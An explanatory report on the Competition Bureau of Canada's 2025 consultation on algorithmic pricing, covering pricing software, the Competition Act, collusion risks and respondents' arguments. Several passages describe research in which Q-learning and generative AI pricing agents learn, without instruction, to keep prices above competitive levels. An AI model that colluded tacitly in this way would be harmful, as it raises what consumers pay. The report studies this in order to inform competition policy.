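# The Competition Bureau of Canada's 2025 consultation on algorithmic pricing and competition

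## Pricing algorithms, Canadian competition law and the road to the consultation

In 2025, the Competition Bureau, which enforces Canada's competition law, asked for public comment on algorithmic pricing and competition. Algorithmic pricing is the use of automated algorithms to set or recommend prices from data, often in real time. The Bureau published a discussion paper on June 10, 2025, took comments until August 4, and reported on them in January 2026 (Competition Bureau, 2026).

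Some accounts place the consultation in 2024, probably because the Competition Bureau held a broader consultation on artificial intelligence (AI) and competition that year. The Bureau lists the two separately, and in a submission to the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, it described a consultation on AI and a later one on algorithmic pricing.

### How pricing software works

The Competition Bureau's discussion paper for the consultation, *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2025), reports that over 60 companies in Canada offered algorithmic services that they claimed would help businesses optimise their prices. These services generally combine automation, price optimisation and data. An algorithm, meaning a set of instructions, runs without a person carrying out each step. It analyses data to find the most profitable price, then either sets that price or suggests it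 to a human decision-maker. The data may concern customers (their demographics, online behaviour and past purchases) or the market (demand, stock levels and rivals' prices).

The Bureau illustrated this with an imaginary online electronics shop. The shop's algorithm may raise the price of a smartphone a little if it is selling fast and stock is low, or lower it if stock is high and demand is weak. It may also respond when a competitor changes the price of a similar laptop. The Bureau's definition includes software that only recommends prices, so a hotel manager who approves a suggested rate is using algorithmic pricing.

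Pricing algorithms differ in whether they learn. A rules-based algorithm follows conditions that a person wrote in advance. In the Bureau's example, a seller of a musician's memorabilia sets the software to raise prices automatically once the number of buyers passes a certain figure. The rule stays the same until a person rewrites it. An AI-driven algorithm in the same shop could draw on customers' browsing and purchase histories, and on events such as an upcoming concert. It would record how the market reacted to each price and use that information to choose the next one, with a goal such as maximum profit.

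The Bureau called this process reinforcement learning and described it, rather loosely, as learning from data and continuously updating it. In computer science the term is narrower. A program tries an action, receives a numerical reward (here, profit), and gradually comes to favour the actions that have earned the highest rewards. Nobody tells it which prices to charge, and its designers may struggle to explain why it settled on them. The Bureau called this the black box issue. Other pricing tools can use machine learning only to forecast demand and leave the pricing rule to people.

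### Dynamic and personalised prices

The Bureau also distinguished pricing algorithms by the kind of data they use. Dynamic pricing adjusts prices to market conditions such as demand, stock or rivals' prices. Personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, uses data about a person or group to tailor the price to them.

The example of dynamic pricing was a ride-hailing trip that costs $30 on a rainy night during a concert and $15 at an off-peak hour on a cool summer day. High demand and the concert raise the first price, and so does the rain, because it leaves people with fewer other ways to travel. The algorithm also factors in what a competitor is offering. Purely dynamic pricing uses no information about the passenger, so two people who request the same ride at the same moment see the same price.

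The Bureau illustrated personalised pricing with two hypothetical customers who want a hotel room in the same city on the same dates. Customer A travels on business, often books suites at the last minute and belongs to the loyalty programme. The hotel offers Customer A a deluxe king room at $300 a night, or an upgrade at $400 to a junior suite with breakfast and lounge access. Customer B books early, stays in economy hotels and has searched for discounts on other sites. The hotel offers Customer B a standard queen room at $200, or at $175 without the right to cancel or change the booking.

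The hotel example is less clear than the ride example because it does not show one product at two prices. The two customers are looking at different rooms, and B's cheapest rate comes with worse terms. The hotel has personalised which offers each person sees. This may well be closer to how firms behave, but it is harder to detect than a plain difference in price. The Bureau also acknowledged that firms may feed both kinds of data into one algorithm, which can make it hard to tell dynamic from personalised pricing in practice.

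Behind personalised pricing lies an older idea in economics, price discrimination, which means charging people different prices for the same product according to what they would pay. Willingness to pay is the highest price a given customer would accept. Economists distinguish three degrees of discrimination:

- In the first degree, the seller predicts each customer's willingness to pay exactly and charges that amount.
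- In the second degree, the price varies with the terms of sale, as with a discount for buying in bulk.
- In the third degree, the price varies between groups that the seller can identify, as when students and seniors pay a lower bus fare.

A simple example shows why sellers want the information. Suppose three customers would pay $10, $8 and $5 for an item that costs $4 to supply. The most profitable single price is $8, at which two people buy and the seller makes $8. If the seller knows what each customer would pay, it can charge $10, $8 and $5 and make $11. The third customer, who wouldn't buy at the single price, now gets the item. But the first pays $2 more than before, and no customer keeps any of the gain from the trade. Whether buyers as a group benefit depends on the numbers and on whether competitors can win over the customers who face high prices.

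Real sellers have only estimates, and the quality of the estimates depends on the data. The Bureau described three sources:

- Publicly available information includes competitors' online prices and promotions.
- Internal information systems hold a firm's own sales and stock figures, along with what it knows about its customers. Firms gather some of that through loyalty programmes, and some as a condition of providing a service.
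- External information providers sell data or analysis. One supplier may sell ready-made pricing software to many companies in an industry, each of which feeds its own data into the system.

An in-house algorithm that uses a retailer's own records raises questions mainly about its effect on customers. Software that pools data from several competitors also raises the question of whether they still set their prices independently.

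### What the Competition Act prohibits

The Government of Canada's *Competition Act* (1985) governs both questions and applies to every sector of the economy. The Bureau, under the Commissioner of Competition, investigates but does not impose penalties. It refers criminal matters to the federal Director of Public Prosecutions and takes most civil matters to the Competition Tribunal, a body with expertise in economics, business and law.

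Section 45 makes it a crime for competitors to agree to fix or control prices, to divide up customers or markets, or to restrict output. Prosecutors need not show that the agreement caused harm. In draft guidelines on collaboration between competitors, the Competition Bureau (2020) described such agreements as unlawful *per se* because they are so likely to damage competition that their effects need no detailed inquiry. A restraint is exempt from section 45 if it is reasonably necessary to a broader agreement that is itself lawful.

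Prosecutors must prove the agreement beyond reasonable doubt. A court may infer one from circumstantial evidence, with or without direct evidence that the parties communicated. The Bureau's draft referred to a "meeting of the minds", which the parties may reach explicitly or tacitly, and a tacit agreement still counts as an agreement. Economists, however, use "tacit collusion" to mean that competitors keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or agreeing. Section 45 does not make that a crime, which is why the distinction matters so much for software that might arrive at high prices on its own.

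Section 90.1 of the Competition Act, the civil agreements provision, covers a wider range of agreements but requires proof that an agreement has substantially prevented or lessened competition in a market, is doing so, or is likely to. If the Tribunal finds this, it can prohibit anyone from carrying out the agreement. If that would not restore competition, it can order further steps, including the sale of assets. The Tribunal may consider barriers to entry, network effects and any effect on price, quality, choice or consumer privacy, but it may not base its finding on market shares alone.

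Abuse of dominance does not require an agreement between firms. Section 79 of the Competition Act applies where one or more firms "substantially or completely control" a line of business. The Competition Bureau's *Abuse of Dominance Enforcement Guidelines* (2019) treat such control as a substantial degree of market power. The Tribunal can order a dominant firm to stop either a practice of anti-competitive acts or conduct that substantially harms competition, or is likely to, for some reason other than superior competitive performance. Section 78 defines an anti-competitive act as one intended to have a predatory, exclusionary or disciplinary effect on a competitor, or an adverse effect on competition. Its eleven examples include selling below acquisition cost to eliminate a competitor and imposing "excessive and unfair selling prices".

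The Competition Act's rules on deceptive marketing cover what a firm tells the public. Section 52 makes it a crime to promote a product or business interest by knowingly or recklessly making a representation that is false or misleading in a material respect. Section 74.01 is the civil counterpart and doesn't require proof of knowledge or recklessness. Under either section, a case can succeed without evidence that anyone was deceived, and the general impression counts as well as the literal meaning. Both sections treat it as misleading to advertise a price that nobody can obtain because of fixed mandatory charges, a practice known as drip pricing, but neither requires a seller to charge everyone the same price.

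The sanctions vary a good deal. These are the maximums in the wording in force in the first half of 2026, in Canadian dollars:

| Provision | Who decides | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Section 45, criminal conspiracy | Criminal court | 14 years in prison, a fine at the court's discretion, or both |
| Section 90.1, civil agreements | Competition Tribunal | The greater of $10 million ($15 million for each later order) and three times the benefit from the agreement* |
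| Section 79, abuse of dominance | Competition Tribunal | The greater of $25 million ($35 million for each later order) and three times the benefit from the practice* |
| Section 52, criminal deceptive marketing | Criminal court | On indictment, 14 years in prison, a fine at the court's discretion, or both; on summary conviction, one year, $200,000, or both |
| Section 74.01, civil deceptive marketing | Tribunal, Federal Court or provincial superior court | For a corporation, the greater of $10 million ($15 million for each later order) and three times the benefit*; for an individual, the greater of $750,000 ($1 million for each later order) and three times the benefit |

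*If the Tribunal or court cannot reasonably determine the benefit, 3% of annual worldwide gross revenue takes its place.

An order to stop abuse of dominance requires either anti-competitive acts or a substantial effect on competition, while a financial penalty requires both. Once the Commissioner seeks a civil order against a firm under section 79 or 90.1, prosecutors cannot bring criminal charges against that firm under section 45 on substantially the same facts.

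### The amendments of 2022 to 2024

Much of this was new when the consultation opened. The *Updated Guide to the Far Reaching and Substantive Changes*, from the Canadian law firm BDP, lists three amending bills and their dates of royal assent: C-19 (June 23, 2022), C-56 (December 15, 2023) and C-59 (June 20, 2024).

The 2022 bill raised maximum penalties, named drip pricing as a deceptive practice and let private parties affected by abuse of dominance go to the Tribunal, according to the Competition Bureau's *Important amendments to the Competition Act come into effect* (2022). It also removed the ceiling on fines for criminal conspiracy. That ceiling was $25 million until June 23, 2023, according to the copy of the law firm's guide on Mondaq, a legal publishing site.

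The bill of December 2023 made the most important change for pricing software. Before then, section 90.1 of the *Competition Act* covered only agreements in which at least two of the parties were competitors (Government of Canada, 2022). A software supplier and the landlord or retailer who buys its product do not normally compete, so a contract between just the two of them fell outside the section. The Competition Bureau (2023) explained in its guide to the amendments that from December 15, 2024, the section would also cover agreements between non-competitors if a significant purpose of the agreement, or of part of it, was to harm competition and the agreement actually prevented or lessened competition substantially.

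The purpose condition is hard to meet because a supplier can usually point to some ordinary commercial reason for a contract. The Competition Bureau's *Changes to the Provisions on Mergers and Restrictive Trade Practices* (2024) describes an agreement that might qualify, in which a supplier compensates a retailer whenever the retailer has to match a rival's lower price. To avoid paying, the supplier may charge the rivals more or impose minimum prices on them. The rivals also have less reason to cut prices if they know that the retailer can match them at no cost.

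The same bill repealed a defence that had required the Tribunal to weigh an agreement's efficiency gains against its harm to competition. It also loosened the test for abuse of dominance. Previously, the Bureau had to prove dominance, anti-competitive intent and anti-competitive effect before the Tribunal could order anything. Now the Tribunal can order a firm to stop the conduct if the Bureau proves dominance and either intent or effect. The bill raised the maximum penalty for a first order from $10 million to $25 million and kept the alternative based on the firm's gains.

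Parliament added excessive and unfair prices to the list of anti-competitive acts at the same time. But the Bureau advised in its 2024 guidance that high prices are not usually an abuse on their own, and neither is charging some customers more than others. It expected to investigate such claims only rarely.

Bill C-59 followed in June 2024. According to the Competition Bureau's *Significant changes to strengthen the Competition Act become law* (2024), it strengthened provisions including those on anti-competitive agreements and deceptive marketing, and widened private access to the Tribunal. From June 20, 2025, ten days after the algorithmic pricing consultation opened, private parties could bring cases under section 90.1 and ask the Tribunal to order an offender to pay the benefit it had gained to those affected.

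### From artificial intelligence to algorithmic pricing

The Bureau had meanwhile begun asking whether the law could deal with new technology. Its AI consultation ran from March 20 to July 7, 2024 and drew 28 submissions from individuals, consumer groups, think tanks, academics, lawyers, industry associations and large technology companies. On January 27, 2025, the Competition Bureau (2025) announced its report on the submissions. Staff had used AI software to help draft the report.

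The report reached four main conclusions. The first three were that AI was advancing quickly and could either promote or hinder competition, that heavy investment by large established firms deserved watching, and that respondents had welcomed the exercise. The fourth, which led most directly to the next consultation, was that AI can facilitate certain anti-competitive conduct and that it "remains to be seen" whether existing competition law can deal with such conduct effectively.

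In its June 2025 discussion paper, the Competition Bureau returned to the question for pricing algorithms. The US Federal Trade Commission had already launched a study of personalised pricing in 2024, and the UK Competition and Markets Authority had launched one of dynamic pricing the same year. When it announced the paper, the Bureau (2025) said it wanted to better understand algorithmic pricing so that it could "respond swiftly and effectively". According to the paper, the exercise was not meant to produce policy recommendations at that stage.

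Since December 2023, the Commissioner has been able to open a formal market study, with terms of reference that the responsible minister approves, and to ask a court to compel firms to provide information. For algorithmic pricing, the Bureau relied instead on voluntary submissions by online form or post, and promised to publish each one unless its author asked for confidentiality. Companies that sell or use pricing software therefore did not have to disclose how it works.

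The Bureau also changed the deadline after the launch. In the release that the newswire CNW carried on June 10, the Competition Bureau (2025) asked for comments by July 22. The version on the government's website has the same date but gives a deadline of August 4, and the Competition Bureau's *Feedback form* (2025) sets the cut-off at 11:59 pm Pacific time that day. The two versions imply a thirteen-day extension, which lengthened the consultation from six weeks to nearly eight.

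## The June 2025 discussion paper: collusion, personalised prices and the questions asked

The analysis in the Competition Bureau's discussion paper mostly concerns how pricing software may help or harm competition. The Bureau made no policy recommendations in the paper and did not estimate how often these effects occur. It expected them to depend on whether prices are dynamic or personalised, which data the software uses, who owns the data, and the market.

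### How software can help competitors coordinate

The Bureau began with coordination between competitors. Two or more sellers may feed their data into one algorithm that chooses prices to maximise their combined profit. Those prices will usually be higher than the ones the sellers would choose separately. When one seller raises its price, some of its customers go to the other seller. The first seller would treat those customers as lost, but an algorithm that maximises joint profit counts them as a gain for the second.

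High prices of this kind are hard to maintain because each seller can win customers by undercutting the others. The Competition Bureau pointed out that software may also help sellers maintain them, by detecting a price cut and responding with another. A seller that undercuts its rivals may gain a month of extra sales if they check prices once a month, but almost nothing if their software checks every few minutes.

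Competitors may also coordinate through a supplier. In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, a software supplier (the hub) sends competing clients (the spokes) shared signals, such as recommended prices, and may encourage them to follow the recommendations. If the clients also communicate directly with one another, they form a rim, which the Bureau takes to indicate an explicit agreement. Without a rim, each client deals only with the supplier, but if the software pools data from all of them, its recommendations could still resemble the prices a cartel would choose.

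Finally, the Bureau cited research suggesting that AI could learn to coordinate without human instruction. A program rewarded for profit may cut its price, earn more briefly, and then earn less once a rival responds. After enough trials, it may stop cutting prices.

The Bureau used "tacit" for both rimless arrangements and this kind of learned coordination. This is a little confusing because section 45 covers tacit agreements but not tacit collusion.

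The Competition Bureau named several market conditions that make coordination more likely:

- Firms sell similar products, which makes it easier to find the price that maximises their combined profit.
- Prices and other market information are easy to observe, so algorithms have better data.
- Firms interact often, so an algorithm can punish a price cut more effectively.
- There are few firms and high barriers to entry, which make coordination easier to sustain.

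Software can create some of these conditions. Landlords can't see the rents in one another's leases as easily as petrol stations can see one another's posted prices, but a software supplier that collects the landlords' records can see all of those rents.

### A worked example

The Bureau gave no figures for any of this. The invented numbers below show why a seller might follow a high price recommendation even when ignoring it could earn the seller more that day.

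Suppose that two sellers have no costs and that each faces the same demand:

units sold = 100 − 2 × own price + rival's price

If a seller raises its price by $1, it loses two sales, and its rival gains one of them. A seller that takes its rival's price as given earns the most by adding $100 to that price and charging a quarter of the total. When both do this, each charges about $33.30, sells about 67 units and earns about $2,222 per period.

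If both sellers instead use software that maximises their joint profit, the result changes. When they charge the same price, each sells 100 minus that price, and profit is highest at $50. Each seller then sells 50 units and earns $2,500. The price rises by half and buyers get a quarter fewer units, while each seller's profit rises by only an eighth.

Either seller could earn more for a short time by undercutting the other. If its rival stays at $50, a seller that drops to $37.50 sells 75 units and earns $2,812.50, which is $312.50 more than it would have earned by following the recommendation. The rival's profit falls to $1,875. But if the rival's software responds in the next period by going back to the competitive price, both sellers earn about $2,222 again, which is about $278 less per period than they would have made at $50. It therefore takes two periods of retaliation to cancel the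 undercutter's gain.

Undercutting is more profitable the longer a rival takes to respond. If the rival took ten periods to notice the cut, the undercutter would gain $3,125, and retaliation would have to last twelve periods to wipe that out. Software can shorten the delay, which makes undercutting less attractive. The arithmetic is the same whether the sellers arrived at $50 by agreeing on it, following a common supplier or using separate programs that learned to avoid price wars, but the Competition Act treats these cases very differently.

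### Applying the Competition Act to three cases

In the paper, the Competition Bureau said that agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output generally fall under the Act's criminal provisions, and other harmful collaborations under its civil ones. It did not explain how the law would apply to each kind of algorithmic coordination, so the case-by-case analysis here is not the Bureau's.

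**An explicit agreement carried out by software.** If the two sellers agree to charge whatever the software recommends, section 45 applies as usual. The Competition Bureau's draft *Enforcement guidelines* (2020) on collaboration between competitors include agreements to use a common pricing algorithm among possible price-fixing agreements. The sellers need not agree on an actual price, because agreeing on a method of setting prices is enough. According to Mondaq's *Competition Bureau Publishes New Competitor Collaboration Guidelines*, the Bureau kept this point in the final version, provided there is evidence of an actual or tacit understanding to fix or control prices.

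The sellers commit the offence when they make the agreement, even if they never use the software. The supplier may also be liable. In the 2020 draft, the Competition Bureau explained that prosecutors can use the Criminal Code's rules on aiding, abetting and counselling against a party that is not itself a competitor. Its example was a wholesaler that facilitates price-fixing among its retail clients. A software supplier that knowingly did the same for landlords would be in a similar position.

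In a rimless hub-and-spoke arrangement, each seller signs its own contract with the software supplier, hands over its data and follows the pricing recommendations, but the sellers never speak to each other. A section 45 offence requires an agreement with a competitor, and the supplier is not one. A prosecutor would have to prove that the sellers had reached an understanding with each other through the supplier. It might help to show that each seller knew its rivals used the same software and expected them to follow its recommendations.

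It is unclear whether a Canadian court would accept this. The law firm Davies described the Bureau's positions on hub-and-spoke conspiracies in the final guidelines as expansive, and noted that the Bureau cited no judicial authority for them. The Bureau has since gone further by listing shared algorithms among the practices that may turn parallel conduct into evidence of a "meeting of the minds", according to *Competition Bureau Proposes New Cartel Enforcement Guidelines* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Fasken. A court would still need proof beyond reasonable doubt.

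The civil agreements provision, section 90.1, does not require that level of proof, but its main rule does not cover a contract between one seller and the supplier. The Commissioner could ask the Tribunal to treat all the contracts as a single arrangement, or could rely on the section's recent extension to non-competitors, which has a demanding test of purpose.

In draft civil guidelines from October 2025, the Bureau proposed to make that test easier to meet. The law firm Blakes explains that the Bureau would presume a significant anti-competitive purpose whenever an agreement substantially harms competition, unless credible evidence shows otherwise. This presumption is not in the Act, so the Tribunal need not adopt it. The harm could also be hard to prove if the Tribunal looks at each contract separately, because one landlord's subscription may hardly affect a city's rents even if a hundred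 subscriptions together do.

In the last case, each seller uses its own software, with no common supplier, pooled data or contact. Both programs learn that price cuts provoke retaliation, and both settle at $50. Buyers pay the same price a cartel would charge, but neither section 45 nor section 90.1 applies because there is no agreement.

Competition lawyers call it conscious parallelism when firms independently adopt similar conduct while taking account of how their rivals will respond. Fasken quotes the Bureau's 2026 proposed guidelines as stating that "conscious parallelism by itself is not considered an agreement", even when one business raises its price expecting a competitor to follow. The Competition Bureau (2026) said that the proposed guidelines would reflect its approach until it published final ones.

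The limit is sensible because firms in competitive markets also watch and respond to each other's prices, and banning this would stop a shop from matching a rival's discount. It would also be hard to write an order telling a firm to set its prices as if its rivals did not exist.

Abuse of dominance is the one remaining possibility. Two sellers that make up a whole market might be jointly dominant, and the Tribunal no longer needs proof of intent to prohibit their conduct. But the Commissioner would have to show that using the software itself harmed competition. A financial penalty would be even harder to obtain because it also requires an anti-competitive act, which the Government of Canada defines by its intended effect. If the sellers set their programs only to maximise profit, it is unclear whose intention counts.

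The gap is therefore widest in a market with several sellers, none of them dominant alone or together, whose separate programs keep prices high. Whether the rimless hub-and-spoke case falls into the same gap depends on what the courts and the Tribunal will infer from the use of common software.

### What a single firm could do with the same tools

The Bureau then turned to conduct that a firm can engage in alone. In predatory pricing, a dominant firm sells below cost until its competitors leave, then raises prices to recover its losses. This is normally expensive and risky, because the firm must offer the low price to everyone and may never recover the money.

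The Competition Bureau suggested that pricing algorithms may make predation cheaper by identifying the customers most likely to switch. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an established firm has 1,000 customers who each pay $15 for something that costs $10 to supply, and that a new competitor could realistically attract 100 of them. If the firm cuts its price to $9 for everyone, it loses $1,000 per period. If it offers $9 only to those 100 customers, it loses $100 on them but makes $4,500 on the other 900. The competitor then faces a below-cost price for every customer it might win, while the established firm still makes $4,400 overall.

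In this example the firm recovers its losses while the predation is still going on, a possibility the Bureau raised. Algorithms may also help a firm keep to the strategy and build a reputation for cutting prices whenever a competitor enters the market, which could discourage others from entering.

Section 78 of the Competition Act seems to fit this conduct rather well. Besides below-cost selling, it lists "a selective or discriminatory response to an actual or potential competitor" that aims to keep the competitor out or remove it. That wording does not require a price below cost, but the firm must still be dominant, and the purpose may be hard to prove. Offering a discount to customers who are about to leave is also an ordinary way to compete, and those customers benefit from it, at least at first. *ChatCCB* (2025), a commentary on the paper by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, suggested that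 price discrimination could concern the Bureau if a dominant firm or group used it in a way that substantially harmed competition.

Tying and bundling link the sale of one product to another. A customer compares the package with the separate products, if the seller offers them separately, and customers who care less about price are more likely to take the package. The Competition Bureau saw two ways in which algorithms could help the seller:

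- The seller could charge more for the package to customers who are not very sensitive to price, and offer discounts to those who might otherwise go to a competitor.
- A firm with market power in one product could use it to gain an advantage in another, by offering discounts on the package to customers who place less value on the second product.

An internet provider, for example, might offer a cheap package that includes its video service to households that would not have paid much for the service alone. Rival video services would then find it harder to sell to those households.

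Section 77 of the Act covers tied selling, which includes offering a product on better terms to a customer who agrees to take another product as well, so a targeted discount can qualify. But the Tribunal can intervene only if a major supplier engages in the practice or it is widespread, and if the practice excludes competitors in a way that substantially lessens competition or is likely to. The Tribunal cannot prohibit tied selling that is reasonable because of the technological relationship between the products.

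The Bureau's remaining concern was how firms obtain the data. A company that designs a digital service to collect data for a commercial purpose is promoting its own business interest, even if the service is free, so the Act's rules on deceptive marketing apply to what it tells users. The Competition Bureau considered false or misleading statements most likely to raise issues if they concerned:

- whether the company will collect data, and which data
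- how often and why it will collect them, and what it will use them for
- whether it will sell or share them
- whether it will keep them, and how it will maintain and delete them.

Misleading statements about how much control users have over their data would also raise concerns. A shop might tell members of its loyalty programme that it records their purchases only to improve its service, then use the records to set their prices. That could mislead people into sharing data they would otherwise have withheld. If the shop clearly disclosed this use, this objection would largely disappear, though members might pay the same prices.

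### Entry, switching and price comparison

The Competition Bureau thought pricing algorithms could make it harder or easier for new firms to enter a market. AI-driven pricing in particular may require proprietary data, computing power and trained staff, which established firms are more likely to have. But a newcomer could use market data to find the customers most willing to leave an established firm and make them a better offer.

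The effect on switching depends on whether customers are marginal or inframarginal. Marginal customers are willing to pay only about the market price and may leave if they find something better. Inframarginal customers are willing to pay more than they are charged and are less likely to move. A small firm can use an algorithm to target discounts at a large firm's marginal customers. The large firm can do the same to keep them, and can fund the discounts by charging its inframarginal customers more, in the same market or another. A ban on targeted discounts would therefore also take away a tool that helps new firms compete.

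Algorithmic pricing may make it harder for customers to compare prices. People often hear about good deals from friends and relatives, but that information is less useful if the seller would offer them a different price. Prices may also change while someone is shopping around. In the Bureau's example, a customer sees a product for $10, checks other websites, and comes back to find that it costs more. Firms have less reason to compete by cutting prices if customers can't easily tell which one is cheapest.

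The Bureau acknowledged that pricing algorithms have benefits. Firms can respond faster to changes in supply and demand and manage their stock better, which could improve the use of resources and lower production costs. New firms with better pricing strategies may introduce new products and put pressure on established firms. The Bureau added that a greater variety of products could help prevent collusion, because differences in cost make it difficult to calculate the price that would maximise combined profit. This argument is weaker when competitors use the same software supplier, since the software may hold the data needed for that calculation.

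### The eight questions

The Bureau asked four questions after its explanation of algorithmic pricing and four more after its analysis of the effects. The Competition Bureau's feedback form describes four things that it wanted to find out, and the questions fit under them roughly as follows:

| What the Bureau wanted to find out | Questions, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| How firms in Canada use algorithmic pricing, and how common it is | Does the definition leave anything out? How widespread are pricing algorithms, and are AI-driven ones more common than rules-based ones? How is AI changing pricing strategies and competition? |
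| Where the data come from | What sources do pricing algorithms draw on, and how do they turn the data into prices? |
| How it could affect markets and consumers | What are the economic benefits of dynamic and personalised pricing? How do pricing algorithms help and harm competition? How do they affect different groups of consumers, and could they make some more vulnerable? |
| What difficulties it creates for competition authorities | What makes algorithmic pricing, especially the AI-driven kind, challenging for enforcement agencies? |

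The question about how widely the software is used was needed because the Bureau's count of suppliers did not show how many businesses follow their recommendations. The question about data matters for collusion because a seller that uses only its own records poses a different risk from one that shares a supplier's pooled data with its rivals.

In its questions about benefits and consumer groups, the Bureau asked for evidence on who gains and who loses from personalised pricing, which an average price would not show.

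The enforcement question was the closest the Competition Bureau came to asking whether the law was adequate. The Bureau did not ask whether Parliament should amend the Competition Act, but a respondent who thought separate algorithms could learn to keep prices high would have found it hard to answer without discussing amendments.

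## What respondents argued, and the evidence on collusion

The consultation drew 103 respondents, according to Lexpert's *Algorithmic pricing could spur anticompetitive behaviour*, a legal news summary of the What We Heard report. When it released the report on January 22, 2026, the Competition Bureau put the number of submissions at "more than 100". They came from individuals, businesses, industry associations, academics, lawyers and consumer groups, in Canada and abroad. The Bureau grouped their feedback under four themes:

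- Setting or recommending prices dynamically makes markets more efficient.
- Algorithmic pricing can lead to anti-competitive behaviour.
- A lack of transparency about data could harm consumers, workers and competition.
- Government regulation should deal with anti-competitive conduct without stifling innovation.

These are opinions from people and groups that chose to respond. People who have paid surge prices, and associations whose members sell pricing software, have more reason to reply than people who haven't noticed algorithmic pricing. The report therefore can't show how common algorithmic pricing is in Canada or how many Canadians object to it, and Lexpert's phrase "the public believes" overstates the evidence.

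Surveys are better evidence on that point, though the ones respondents cited are old and foreign. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) listed several in its August 2025 submission. In a 2020 Norwegian survey, 20% of firms used pricing algorithms, as did 17% of e-commerce companies in a 2021 Danish survey. In a 2018 European Commission study, mystery shoppers found personalised prices in only 6% of their tests, with a median difference of less than 1.6%.

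### The main positions

ICLE, a research centre that applies economics to law, argued that algorithms amplify whatever is already happening in a market. It said software may make coordination easier in markets prone to it, but human managers could already coordinate there. In competitive markets, it said, software usually strengthens competition. ICLE would judge software by whether the same conduct would be legal if "a guy named Bob" did it by hand, a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission.

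On this view, section 45 needs no change. ICLE said circumstantial evidence of an agreement might include competitors coordinating their adoption or settings of the software, exchanging sensitive information, or agreeing not to depart from the software's recommendations. Using the same supplier would not be enough.

Business groups reached similar conclusions. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Competition Bureau Canada Regarding Discussion Paper on Algorithmic Pricing* called the risk of tacit collusion "generally very low", especially where competition is robust. It offered no evidence for this and cited only one study, a 2018 OECD paper on personalised pricing. The App Association, which represents small software developers, stressed in *Comments of ACT* (2025) that cloud-based pricing tools help newcomers compete with larger firms, and asked the Bureau to judge each case on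 its facts. It accepted that shared algorithms or pooled data could weaken competition. The technology industry association CCIA (2025) added that generative AI was making advanced pricing tools easier to obtain.

The consumer group Option consommateurs was more worried. In *La tarification algorithmique et la concurrence* (2025), it said that shops with electronic shelf labels could raise a price after a customer picks up a product but before they pay. The Competition Act's ban on drip pricing might not help, because it refers to fixed mandatory charges. Constantly changing prices also make it harder to establish a product's ordinary price, and so to prove that an advertised discount is fake.

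Option consommateurs also expected algorithmic collusion to be hard to police. Investigators may find no messages between competitors, be unable to work out why a program set a particular price, and struggle to decide whether the programmer, the user or the supplier is responsible. On data collection, it cited a sweep in which Canada's privacy commissioner found deceptive design in 99% of 145 websites and apps. One example of such design is a bright button to accept tracking beside a pale grey one to refuse it.

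The economists Frédéric Marty and Thierry Warin (2025) disagreed most directly with ICLE. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, they argued that separate programs could keep prices high in a way that existing law would not cover, and that competition authorities might need new powers.

### Does pricing software raise prices through coordination?

In its discussion paper, the Bureau had cited research suggesting that AI can learn to coordinate without human instruction. Respondents on both sides discussed a well-known example, a simulation that Emilio Calvano and colleagues published in 2020. In it, programs repeatedly set prices against each other using Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning.

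A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimates, one for each price it could charge in each situation it might face. Each estimate is the profit that the program can expect from charging that price now and the best prices it knows afterwards. After every round, it corrects the entry it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − *a*) × old estimate + *a* × (profit just earned + *d* × best estimate for the next round)

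The learning rate *a* sets how much one result changes the estimate, and *d* is the weight on future profit. The formula includes only the program's own profit, so it contains no instruction to help a rival.

According to Marty and Warin, Calvano's programs consistently learned to keep prices high. If one program cut its price, the other responded with a short price war, and then both returned to high prices. ICLE describes the result more cautiously, saying the programs "sometimes" ended up at high prices.

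The weight on future profit helps explain the result. In the earlier example of two sellers who each charge $50, undercutting brings in an extra $312.50 immediately but costs about $278 in each period of retaliation. If the retaliation lasts two periods, undercutting is profitable only if the program weights next period's profit at less than about 67% of today's.

This weakens an argument in *Comments to Competition Bureau of Canada Regarding Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2025) by ITIF, a technology policy think tank. ITIF expected AI to destabilise cartels because a program that maximises its own profit will find chances to undercut faster than a person would. That is true of a program that maximises only today's profit, but one that gives enough weight to future profit, and has learned that its rival retaliates, will not undercut.

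The simulation therefore supports the Bureau's claim that AI can learn to coordinate unaided, at least in a simple artificial market. It does not show how often this happens in real markets, where costs change, new competitors arrive and a firm may not tolerate the losses from trial and error. ICLE pointed out that competition authorities had not yet found a proven case of an algorithm that created and sustained collusion on its own.

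Option consommateurs cited a 2024 study by Yuval Makov in which generative AI models learned to charge more than the competitive price, with no explicit means of communicating. This suggests that the problem isn't limited to Q-learning, although the market was again simulated. Makov also concluded that firms may have more reason to favour implicit coordination when customers become more sensitive to price.

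#### Petrol stations in Germany

The most relevant field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices and how fast it responded to competitors. A station might adopt software because its local market is changing, which would distort a simple comparison, so the researchers used adoption across the station's whole brand to help isolate the software's effect.

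ICLE reported that margins rose by roughly 9% on average after stations adopted the software, while Marty and Warin put the figure at around 5%. ICLE reported no meaningful change at stations with no local competitor. Where there were two stations and both adopted the software, margins were 38% higher than where neither had. The increase took about a year to emerge, and stations with the software became more likely to match a rival's price cut but less likely to undercut it.

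If the software had only been better at forecasting demand, stations without competitors should have gained too. The slow increase also fits a learning process. This is the best evidence from outside a simulation in the submissions for the Bureau's claim, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers could not observe the software, and if both stations in a town used the same supplier, the supplier's design could explain the result without independent learning.

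ICLE interpreted the German study as showing softer competition rather than collusion, because there was no evidence of an agreement. That lack of evidence is a good reason to think the stations would not have broken section 45, but it is a weaker answer to the economic concern, which does not depend on an agreement. The results also fit ICLE's view that software amplifies existing conditions, though drivers in towns with two stations paid more as a result.

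#### Higher prices without collusion

Marty and Warin wrote that, in a study of US online retailers by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, retailers with pricing algorithms tended to charge more than those without. ICLE gave the opposite account of the study, writing that retailers whose software updated prices within hours charged less than slower competitors for identical products. But ICLE also reported that consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they did pay, fell by 4.1% overall, while firms' profits rose by 9.6%.

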